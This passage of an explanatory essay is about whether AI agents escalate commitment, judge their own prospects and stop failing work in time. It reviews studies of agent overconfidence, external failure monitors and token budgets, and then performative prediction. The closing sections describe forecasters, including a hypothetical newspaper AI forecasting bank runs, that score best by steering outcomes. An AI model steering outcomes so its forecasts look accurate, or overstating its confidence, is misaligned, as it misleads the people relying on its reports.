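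Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single model on hypothetical investments. Their results are good evidence that the same model can behave very differently when the role and setting change, but weaker evidence of how often an AI system doing real work would escalate its commitment.

### Tests of newer models

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for a sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The experiment compared the model's decisions with and without a sentence about earlier investment, using business cases from the literature and newly invented ones. Some prompts named the effect under study, and some gave the model a personality. The effect was exactly zero in nine of the twelve combinations and below 2 percentage points in the others, compared with about 35 points in people.

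In a different test, naming the experiment made the same model conform to a group's wrong answers, so the sunk-cost result isn't just general resistance to suggestion. But in every sunk-cost case, the model was told that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. It didn't have to work out the return on the next dollar, which is the hard part when effort might still help. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

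*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports shifts of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points in three older models. Its measure combines sunk costs with three other biases, including anchoring, so it doesn't show how much sunk costs contributed.

Agents that act over many steps may fail in ways that a single question can't reveal. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a question, a small collection of documents and a search tool. Before a model started, the researchers filled its record with ten searches along an unproductive path. They counted how often the model reached the productive documents within its next 12 actions. Comparison trials began with ten equally long but irrelevant searches.

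All nine models in this part of the study switched to the productive path every time when they started with no history. With the irrelevant history, eight still did so every time. The dead-end history reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven models, including 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no effect on MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3-Next was affected much more, switching in 87% of trials after the irrelevant history and only 23.5% after the dead end.

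This is persistence, but it may have little to do with sunk costs. The prompt told the models to continue from where they had left off, and a record full of related searches may simply lead them to run more. Describing the earlier work as another assistant's made no detectable difference. If the models were trying to justify their own choices, as Staw thought his students were, we would expect them to persist less when the work was another assistant's.

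An agent can also get stuck because it never gathered enough evidence to change its mind. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents repeatedly chose between a better and a worse partner for 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that kept trying both did much better. This looks like escalation from the outside, but telling the agent to ignore sunk costs would not help, because it would still need to try the other partner.

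Not all models lean towards persistence. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a game in which players choose which of several goals to pursue. Most models differed from people in how long they stuck with a goal, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched more often than the task required. Its frequent failure to give a valid answer probably caused some of this switching.

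### What reduces escalation

Setting a limit in advance is the best-supported remedy. Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies and found less escalation among people who had first set a minimum target for the project. William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997) tested ways to help managers withdraw a failing new product. Only a stopping rule fixed before the launch and bringing in a new decision-maker improved decisions.

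Budgets can also make people stop too early. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people often set a mental budget for a project and quit once they had spent it, even when the next dollar was worth spending. In the $40 project from the previous section, someone who gives up after $20 of failed work stops exactly when finishing becomes worthwhile. A limit should therefore be based on the success curve, if it can be estimated, rather than on what feels like a reasonable amount to lose.

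The evidence for a separate reviewer is less consistent. In Staw's experiment, students who had inherited a failing investment gave it $3.6 million less than those who had chosen it, but later studies cast doubt on that difference. In a working organisation, Sidney Barton, Dennis Duchon and Kenneth Dunegan tested giving the later decision to someone new and found conditional support for it. Reducing the risk that the project would fail did not reduce escalation. If people persist because they still believe in their first choice, a new reviewer who shares that belief won't help.

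An AI model brought in to review another model's work may also stay on a dead-end path if it reads the whole history. Xiao and Yu found that a model was about as likely to stay on one when the notes came from another assistant as when they were its own. The reviewer might do better if it were given only the evidence and asked to estimate the return on further work, although the experiment didn't test this.

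Simonson and Staw also found that people escalated less when they expected to explain how they had made the decision than when they expected to be judged on the result. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 attempt to repeat this finding with closely matched materials, which failed. The researchers then ran a second experiment with a stronger version of the treatment, but FORRT classes the replication as a failure overall, so there is little reason to rely on this remedy.

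Instructions to models have had mixed effects, and a prompt that helps one model may harm another. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that telling older models to act as rational investors modestly reduced their biases on standard questions about preferences and beliefs. The other prompts they tried didn't help. Huang and colleagues found that warning models about faulty heuristics reduced accuracy by 4.4% on the group of biases that includes sunk costs. When models had received a wrong hint, Xiao and Yu's instruction to look for evidence against their leading answer raised accuracy by 40 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but lowered it by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5.

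An operator can enforce a spending cap from outside instead of relying on a model's judgement. The cap will sometimes be wrong, but a moderate error costs little on average. Suppose an operator caps spending at $55 on the $100 task, but the task had a 95% chance of being solvable and the right cap was $87. Stopping at $55 loses about $20 of expected value, but the agent reaches the cap only 11% of the time, so the average loss is about $2.20. If the operator instead sets the cap at $87 when the true chance was 80%, the average loss is about $3.10.

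## Check whether AI agents judge their prospects and stop in time

A spending cap is the same for every task. An AI agent that could judge its own chances of success would do better, because it could decline hopeless tasks and abandon failing ones before reaching the cap. This takes three separate abilities.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose an agent takes on 100 of the $100 contracts, of which 80 are solvable. If it gives every task an 80% chance of being solvable, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks to decline. Discrimination is the ability to tell tasks the agent can do from tasks it can't. An agent that gives 99% to each solvable task and 95% to each unsolvable one discriminates perfectly, but a client who believed those figures would pay for work on all 100. Early recognition means spotting a failure while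 there is still money to save, so an agent that identifies the 20 unsolvable tasks only after spending $55 on each has saved nothing.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that the agent gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

During a long task, the useful estimate is the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses this target because a long task can have many valid paths, so it is hard to call any single step right or wrong. The paper also separates foresight from the effects of task difficulty and run length. If hard tasks and long runs fail more often, an agent could score well by giving them all low odds, without noticing how its own attempt was going.

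A failed attempt doesn't prove that the task was impossible, either. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes tasks that nobody could complete, perhaps because a prerequisite is missing, from feasible tasks that a particular agent fails. A missing prerequisite is a reason to drop the task, but one agent's failure may only be a reason to try another agent.

### Estimates before and during the work

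In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested language models' calibration and discrimination in three experiments. The experiments used programming tasks with checkable results, unlike the invented investments that Barkett and colleagues gave to o4-mini.

In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chances. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve and which they would fail. Overconfidence fell as general ability rose among Claude models, but not among Llama or GPT models.

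The second experiment offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. On average, accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing, and accepting only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Models could see the results of their earlier contracts. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences.

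GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose even though its discrimination hadn't improved. An agent with some discrimination can profit if it is willing to decline contracts. For example, a model that accepts the half of the contracts it is more confident about, and solves 60% of them, earns 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 10 cents per contract offered.

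The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. A model that estimates its chance of success at 70% expects to gain 40 cents from a contract, so it accepts, but if the true chance is 50%, it gains nothing on average. An agent following a stopping rule would likewise overspend if it overestimated its chance of success.

In the third experiment, five OpenAI models and five Claude models tried to fix 499 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each could use up to 70 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test, and after every call it estimated its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident.

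A well-calibrated agent may grow more confident on a particular task, for instance because it has found the bug, but its average estimate over all tasks should stay equal to the share it eventually solves. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. At first they therefore got better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but they ended up worse at it than when they started. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others. The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these results describe the models of 2024 and 2025.

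### A second copy as the judge

A separate copy of a model can also judge the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in February on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems. The table shows the judges' average estimates during the run and after reading the finished solution.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the work |
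|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work in this study, whereas the Sonnet models in the earlier study became more confident. The instructions, which told the judges to look for signs of confusion, may explain some of the difference. The drop in confidence was of little use for deciding when to stop, because average confidence in successful runs stayed within 5 points of that in failed runs. A rule that stopped runs with low estimates would have ended many that went on to succeed. Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception. Its discrimination score rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it solved only 22 tasks, too few to be sure.

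Seeing the finished solution seems to have made the judges more confident. In one case where the solution failed, a judge that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. A judge that had seen the plausible-looking solution estimated 82%.

Telling the judge to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave better calibration. This model overestimates by 38 points on average. Subtracting that amount from every estimate would correct the average, but it wouldn't show an operator which run to stop.

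### When the alarm comes

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) directly tested whether agents can judge their prospects early. It covered box-pushing puzzles, questions that require several searches, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed each one up to every turn and asked the model to estimate a range for how much more it would need to spend to finish, or to say that finishing was impossible. Because the questions came afterwards, they didn't use up the agent's budget.

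In every environment, all five models more often underestimated than overestimated the budget they still needed. In failed runs, they still judged the task feasible in more than 70% of their answers after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if each run had ended at the first answer of "impossible".

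| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms, per turn of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 37% | 2.2% |

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and operators usually pay by the token. Overall success rates fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings look large for an alarm that usually comes so late, probably in part because the rule acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have reversed that judgment a turn later. Long runs also account for a larger share of the tokens and give the model more chances to raise the alarm. Savings were near zero on the search questions, where most runs ended before any alarm.

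Some of this ability is easy to train. On the box-pushing puzzles, training a small model on examples raised the accuracy of its feasible-or-impossible answers from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the remaining cost was harder, and even after further training, only 47% of the model's estimated ranges contained the true figure.

Agents may find it especially difficult to recognize early whether they will succeed in research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions that required long web searches or expert knowledge. After an agent had finished, its stated confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones well, with an average score of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure the researchers tried averaged more than 0.60. Average confidence at that point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

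The agents often changed direction, which helps explain the weak early signal. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. If an agent doubts an approach it is about to abandon, that doubt is of little use for judging its final answer. For the same number of steps, letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low gave better accuracy than interrupting it to reconsider. Restarting can't recover the steps used on the first attempt, but it uses the confidence estimate from the end of the run, when it is most reliable.

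Early estimates were better on command-line tasks, where three of the models scored between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a command can change files and so limit what the agent can do later, whereas a failed web search leaves nothing to undo.

An agent that runs out of tokens might still have failed with more. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn a language model's abilities into a cheap, reusable tool. Many ran out, and when the researchers let them continue, some improved substantially, but most still did worse than the original model answering directly.

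### The cost of stopping wrongly

An operator who acts on an alarm can mistakenly end a run that would have succeeded (a false stop) or keep paying for one that can't succeed (a false continuation). The $100 contract shows what each mistake costs.

After $20 of work on each of 100 contracts, about 29 solvable and 20 unsolvable tasks remain, and the stopping rule allows another $35 on each. Continuing with an unsolvable task therefore wastes $35. Continuing with a solvable one succeeds 83% of the time and costs about $17 on average, so wrongly stopping one loses an average of $66.

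Suppose a monitor checks each unsolved task once, and flags half of the unsolvable tasks and 10% of the solvable ones. This corresponds to a discrimination score of 0.70, which is typical of the halfway scores on command-line tasks. The table compares a check after $20 of spending with one after $44, which is four-fifths of the $55 limit. The amounts are totals for 100 contracts.

| When the monitor checks | Saved on unsolvable tasks | Lost on solvable tasks | Net gain before the monitor's cost |
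|---|---|---|---|
| After $20 | $355 | $195 | $159 |
| After $44 | $111 | $30 | $81 |

The early check is worth paying for if it costs less than about $3.20 per unsolved task. The late check is worth about half as much.

The gain depends heavily on how often the monitor stops solvable tasks. The early monitor flags 10% of them, and with a $100 prize it would lose money overall if it flagged more than 18%. With a $1,000 prize, the contractor should be willing to spend up to $106. Continuing an unsolvable task then wastes $86, while stopping a solvable one loses $966, so the break-even rate falls to 3%. An operator should therefore consider what a success is worth before setting a fixed target, such as keeping 90% of successful runs.

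### Stopping agents from outside

An external monitor doesn't have to rely on what the agent reports. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple classifiers to predict failure from a model's internal activity after each of its first six rounds of work. A run ended if its predicted risk exceeded the threshold for any round. The researchers set the six thresholds together because a successful run has to pass every check. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, only 96% may pass both.

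The July study tested three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. The method saved between 25% and 60% of all tokens generated when its thresholds were meant to keep 90% of successful runs, and between 14% and 45% when the target was 95%. A monitor that used only the agent's visible behaviour saved less. For Qwen3-1.7B in the shop, at the 95% target, it saved 10% of tokens, compared with 42% for the method that used internal signals.

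These figures come from replaying recorded runs. Ruan and colleagues didn't measure dollar costs or test whether the saved tokens were enough for useful retries. The method also needs data from past successes and access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. Certifying with 95% confidence that a monitor keeps 99% of successful runs takes at least 299 successful runs, however good the monitor is.

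*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested controllers during live runs in October. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each of 21 command-line tasks three times under each of five arrangements: no controller, fixed rules, Claude Haiku 5.5, a very cheap decision model called Jev 1.13, and a placebo that gave random advice in the proportions Jev had used in earlier runs. The controller made a decision when commands kept failing, when the agent seemed stuck, every ten steps, and when the agent asked to finish. It could let the agent carry on, suggest a change of approach, ask it to check its work, or abandon the run.

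The agent passed 73% of attempts both with Jev and without any controller, but Jev raised the average cost per attempt by 19%. Jev's decisions cost only about $0.00008 each. The extra cost came from the additional work the agent did after receiving advice.

On requests to finish, Jev was better than Haiku at distinguishing runs that would pass from runs that would fail, with a discrimination score of 0.78 compared with 0.60. But it was badly calibrated. It gave completed runs an average 50% chance of passing, and 87% of them passed. In a replay of 53 requests, Jev would have triggered more checking in 29 cases, and 23 of those runs had passed without it. Since 87% of the completed runs already passed, even a perfect check could have raised their pass rate by only 13 points.

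Most of the waste came from runs in which the agent never asked to finish. Of the 17 failures without a controller, 10 ended this way, at a time or spending limit. Only abandoning those runs early would have saved money. Controllers had the option to abandon a run in only 189 of the 315 trials, and they never used it. On one task, all 15 attempts ran until they hit a limit.

The placebo cost about the same as having no controller, and its pass rate was similar to Jev's. Vats concludes that Jev's choices added the cost, not the interruptions themselves. But the placebo requested fewer checks (0.33 per attempt, compared with Jev's 0.51), so the number of interruptions may explain part of the difference in cost.

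Monitoring can also cost too much. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a simple test for whether stopping early lowers the cost per solved task:

g > m + r.

Here g is the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m is the monitor's cost as a share of the original running costs, and r is the share of successes lost. The best discrimination score in the October study was 0.75, when Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Stopping runs early avoided 16% of the running costs but lost 4% of the successes, and monitoring cost 45% of the original running costs. As a result, the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

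Liang and colleagues instead trained small models to recognise failure from an agent's last three actions and their results. On the same benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, monitoring 425 tasks this way cost 44 cents, compared with $33.20 using GPT-5.6 Sol. The small monitor lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successes.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what else the operator could do with the money. Without the monitor, the 425 runs cost $28.44 and solved 306 tasks. The monitor saved about $1.55 but lost three solutions, or about 50 cents saved per solution lost. An operator who has only these 425 tasks should use the monitor only if a solution is worth less than that. An operator with a fixed budget and many similar tasks waiting could use the $1.55 to solve about 17 more.

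The same monitor lost 28% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successes on SWE-bench Pro, although the researchers had set its threshold to lose at most 5%. Successful runs there were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake. It still lowered the cost per solved task by 24%, but an operator with no other tasks to fund would benefit only if a solution was worth less than about 1.6 times the average cost of one without the monitor. Anyone moving a monitor to a new kind of task should therefore set the threshold again.

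### What further effort would add

These studies mostly measure the chance that a run will succeed. To decide whether to finish a run or abandon it, an operator also needs to know the remaining cost. With a $100 prize, a run with a 20% chance of success is worth finishing for another $5, but a run with a 40% chance isn't worth another $60. Lin and colleagues' question about remaining spending is therefore useful, even though models answered it badly.

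To set a budget, the operator needs to know how much increasing it would raise the chance of success. Some training methods come closer to this. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained models on pairs of nearly identical medical interviews. In one interview, the last answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, so the model should stop. In the other, a less useful question left the chance below 30%, so the model should continue. Models trained this way stopped at better times than models fine-tuned in other ways. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method that scores how much each step has added, because models tend to overrate their overall position. With a small budget, it outperformed parallel attempts that used four times the budget. However, the progress from one step is only a rough guide to what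 the next will achieve.

The best measurements of how agents' success varies with their token budget come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's tests on narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. A cap of 10 million would have stopped the agents before they solved any of these tasks. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

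These curves avoid a problem with ordinary records, in which the hardest tasks often receive the most effort. The researchers can give every task a large budget and count how many the agent has solved at each level of spending. But an agent might work differently if it knew its budget was small, so the curve may not show exactly how many tasks it would solve under a lower cap.

AISI also reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling adds d, the slope of the success curve is d/(x ln 2), and the best budget to commit in advance is

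x = V × d/ln 2.

If the prize is $100 and each doubling of the budget raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the best budget is about $7.20. Doubling it again would cost another $7.20 and add only $5 to the expected prize. Here, doubling the prize doubles the best budget, whereas in the contract it adds a fixed $13.86 to the budget.

The curve also differs between models. AISI compared seven models, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack on a company network, while Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI found no plateau. A token limit that suited an older model may therefore stop a newer one too soon.

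Evaluators commonly report a model's score at the point where extra spending stops helping much. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) pointed out in July that this point doesn't exist if the score never levels off. One alternative is to report how much spending it takes for a model to reach a given score.

*UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, from The Decoder, reports that more computation helped most on tasks where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. On a benchmark of medical tasks, every model's performance levelled off within the standard budget. The institute also found that the time a human expert needs for a task helps predict how many tokens an agent will use, so operators can use that time as a starting point for setting a token cap.

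The way an agent carries out actions can also affect its success rate and token use. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller and plotted what the success rate would have been if every run had stopped at a given number of tokens. An agent that wrote programs combining several robot actions used 65% fewer tokens and had a 14% higher success rate than one that used ordinary tool calls.

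An average curve like this is enough for choosing a common cap before work starts, but it can mislead an operator deciding whether to extend a particular run. Suppose spending another $10 on each task raises the success rate across a benchmark by 5 percentage points, and each success earns a $100 prize. The extra work adds an average of only $5 to the expected prize, so it isn't worth buying for every task. But if the whole gain comes from a tenth of the tasks, the success rate on those tasks rises by 50 points, and spending the extra $10 on one of them adds $50. To find out which runs are worth extending, researchers could save copies of half-finished runs, continue them with different limits, and compare the results.

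## Forecast success when the forecast itself changes effort

People often decide how much effort to put into a project by estimating how likely it is to succeed. If more effort improves the odds, that estimate helps bring about the result it was meant to predict.

Suppose a funder asks for a single forecast f, the probability that a project will succeed, and then spends $50 × f on it. Success pays $100 and follows the S-shaped curve x²/(x² + 400). A forecast of f therefore produces a chance of success of

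r(f) = (50f)²/((50f)² + 400) = f²/(f² + 0.16).

A forecast of 0.5 leads the funder to spend $25, which gives a 61% chance of success, so the forecast is too low. A forecast f is accurate only if r(f), the chance of success after that forecast, equals f. This holds at f = 0 and at the two solutions of f² − f + 0.16 = 0, which are 0.2 and 0.8. The funder spends nothing after a forecast of 0, $10 after 0.2 and $40 after 0.8, and in each case the chance of success matches the forecast.

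A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts. A stable forecast is one that turns out accurate after people have acted on it. This project has three stable forecasts, so a forecaster could issue any of them and have a perfect record.

### Where repeated revision leads

A forecaster whose first forecast is wrong might hope to correct it through experience. Suppose the funder backs many similar projects, and after each batch the forecaster uses that batch's success rate as the next forecast.

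| Revisions | Starting from 0.15 | Starting from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.616 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.797 |

The two forecasters move apart because the slope of r(f), which is 0.32f/(f² + 0.16)², equals 1.6 at f = 0.2. A forecast that is 0.01 above 0.2 raises the success rate by about 0.016, so the next forecast is further from 0.2. At f = 0.8 the slope is 0.4, so each revision removes more than half of a small error. At f = 0 the slope is zero, and small errors vanish almost at once.

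The forecast of 0.2 is still stable in the sense defined above, because it proves accurate. But a forecaster who misses it slightly will end up at 0 or 0.8. At 0, the funder spends nothing, so neither of them ever learns what spending $40 would have achieved.

Revision can also cycle between inaccurate forecasts. Suppose the funder spends most on the projects with the worst forecasts, so that a project with forecast f receives $50 × (1 − f). A forecast of 0.8 now leads to $10 of spending and a 20% success rate, while a forecast of 0.2 leads to $40 and an 80% success rate. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and keeps revising gradually settles into alternating between these two forecasts, each of which is wrong by 60 percentage points. A forecast of about 0.55 would be accurate, but the forecaster doesn't reach it by revising.

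Both kinds of feedback occur in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two examples. If a forecast says a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. This makes the death more likely, so the forecast will look accurate even if it did harm. When a patient is expected to be back in hospital soon, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return, and the forecast will look inaccurate even if it did good.

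### Accuracy does not settle which forecast is best

The next table compares five forecasts for the original funder, who spends $50 × f. The squared error is the square of the difference between the outcome and the forecast, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

| Forecast | Spending | Chance of success | Average squared error | Net payoff, $100 prize | Net payoff, $35 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
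| 0 | $0 | 0% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.20 | $10 | 20% | 0.16 | $10.00 | −$3.00 |
| 0.72 | $36 | 76% | 0.18 | $40.42 | −$9.25 |
| 0.80 | $40 | 80% | 0.16 | $40.00 | −$12.00 |
| 0.98 | $49 | 86% | 0.14 | $36.72 | −$19.00 |

As before, the best budget is about $36 with a $100 prize and nothing with a $35 prize. To get the funder to spend $36, the forecaster would have to forecast a 72% chance of success, although the actual chance would then be 76%. With the $100 prize, the best stable forecast, 80%, lowers the funder's expected payoff by only about 42 cents. Changing the prize doesn't change which forecasts are accurate, so the funder can't decide whether to back the project from accuracy alone.

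Rewarding accuracy can make the problem worse. The average squared error is

(r(f) − f)² + r(f) × (1 − r(f)).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. A forecaster who can't affect the result can only reduce the first term. Here the forecaster can also reduce the second, and does best by forecasting 0, which makes failure certain.

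Banning low forecasts wouldn't make the forecaster honest. A forecaster who had to choose a number of at least 0.5 would score best by choosing about 0.98. That overstates the chance of success by 12 percentage points, but it leads to more spending, which makes the result more predictable. An AI agent whose stated confidence sets its budget is in a similar position, so the overconfidence researchers have measured in such agents could also cause overspending.

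### A general theory

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a theory of this problem for machine learning. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, which in our example are just the number f. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arises once people act on the model, Z a case drawn from it, and ℓ(Z; θ) the model's loss on that case, such as its squared error. The performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

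PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases it brings about, so retraining on those cases would leave it unchanged. In our example with squared error, the forecasts 0, 0.2 and 0.8 are all stable, and 0 is also optimal.

An optimal model need not be stable. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added, a coin's chance of heads is 0.475 plus a quarter of the forecast probability of heads. The only stable forecast, meaning one that matches the chance it produces, is about 63%. But the expected squared error is lowest with a forecast of 70%, which raises the chance of heads to 65% and so makes the coin slightly more predictable.

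Perdomo and colleagues also give a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model. If the settings change by some distance, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε times that distance.
- β measures the smoothness of the loss. If the settings or the data change by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.
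- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A larger γ ties the best settings more tightly to the data.

Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the models move closer together if that ratio is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never converge if any one of the assumptions fails.

For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In our example, ε is the steepest slope of r(f), about 1.62, so the theorem does not apply. If the funder spent only $30 × f, the steepest slope would be about 0.97, and retraining would always converge to 0, the only stable forecast under that rule. The funder would then give up on a project that earns about $39 on average when it receives $30.

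### When the only stable point is the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss doesn't depend too strongly on the data and the world doesn't respond too strongly to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed how little this can guarantee. In their example, the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, and the data point z always equals εθ. The performative risk is therefore

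PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ) × θ².

Whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to θ = 0, which has the highest risk of all.

We can read this as a business problem by treating the loss as negative profit. Suppose a firm runs a network of size θ at a cost of θ²/2 and charges a price z per unit of size. Customers value a larger network more, so they will pay 0.75θ per unit. Profit is then 0.75θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.25θ², and a network of size 10 earns 25. But a firm that takes last year's price as fixed will choose a size equal to that price, because that size would maximize profit if the price stayed the same. The network shrinks from 10 to 7.5, then to about 5.6, and continues toward zero, with profit falling each year.

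Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data respond to the model, then using that estimate to choose the model. The firm would have to notice that its price depends on its size. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why this is harder than finding a stable model. A funder can check that a forecast of 0.8 is stable by spending $40 each on enough projects and seeing whether 80% succeed. To check that no other forecast would be better, the funder also needs to know how often projects would succeed at other levels of spending.

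### Calibrated forecasts can still be bad

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether public forecasts could be accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate forecasts can exist. For a single probability, if the chance of the event changes continuously with the forecast, a graph of one against the other must meet the diagonal where they are equal.

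Perdomo adds that a forecaster can find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if people's reactions jump at some threshold. The forecaster may need to randomise, and the guaranteed limit on error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

Calibrated forecasts can still be as uninformative as possible. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast matches the actual chance. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a tiny amount more can be arbitrarily close to perfectly calibrated, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 would give an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

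Whether that is an improvement depends on the event. Preventing a disease makes it more predictable, but so does cancelling a good project.

### Paying forecasters for accuracy

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters who can't influence an event get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is one such rule. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome when their forecasts affect it, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this.

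Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that for a broad class of smooth, randomly chosen responses to the forecast, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. In their simulations with a version of squared error, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%.

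One of their examples is a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same average squared error, 0.09, although a run is far more likely after the second. Forecasting a run with certainty scores best, with an average squared error of 0.054, because it makes a run about 95% likely.

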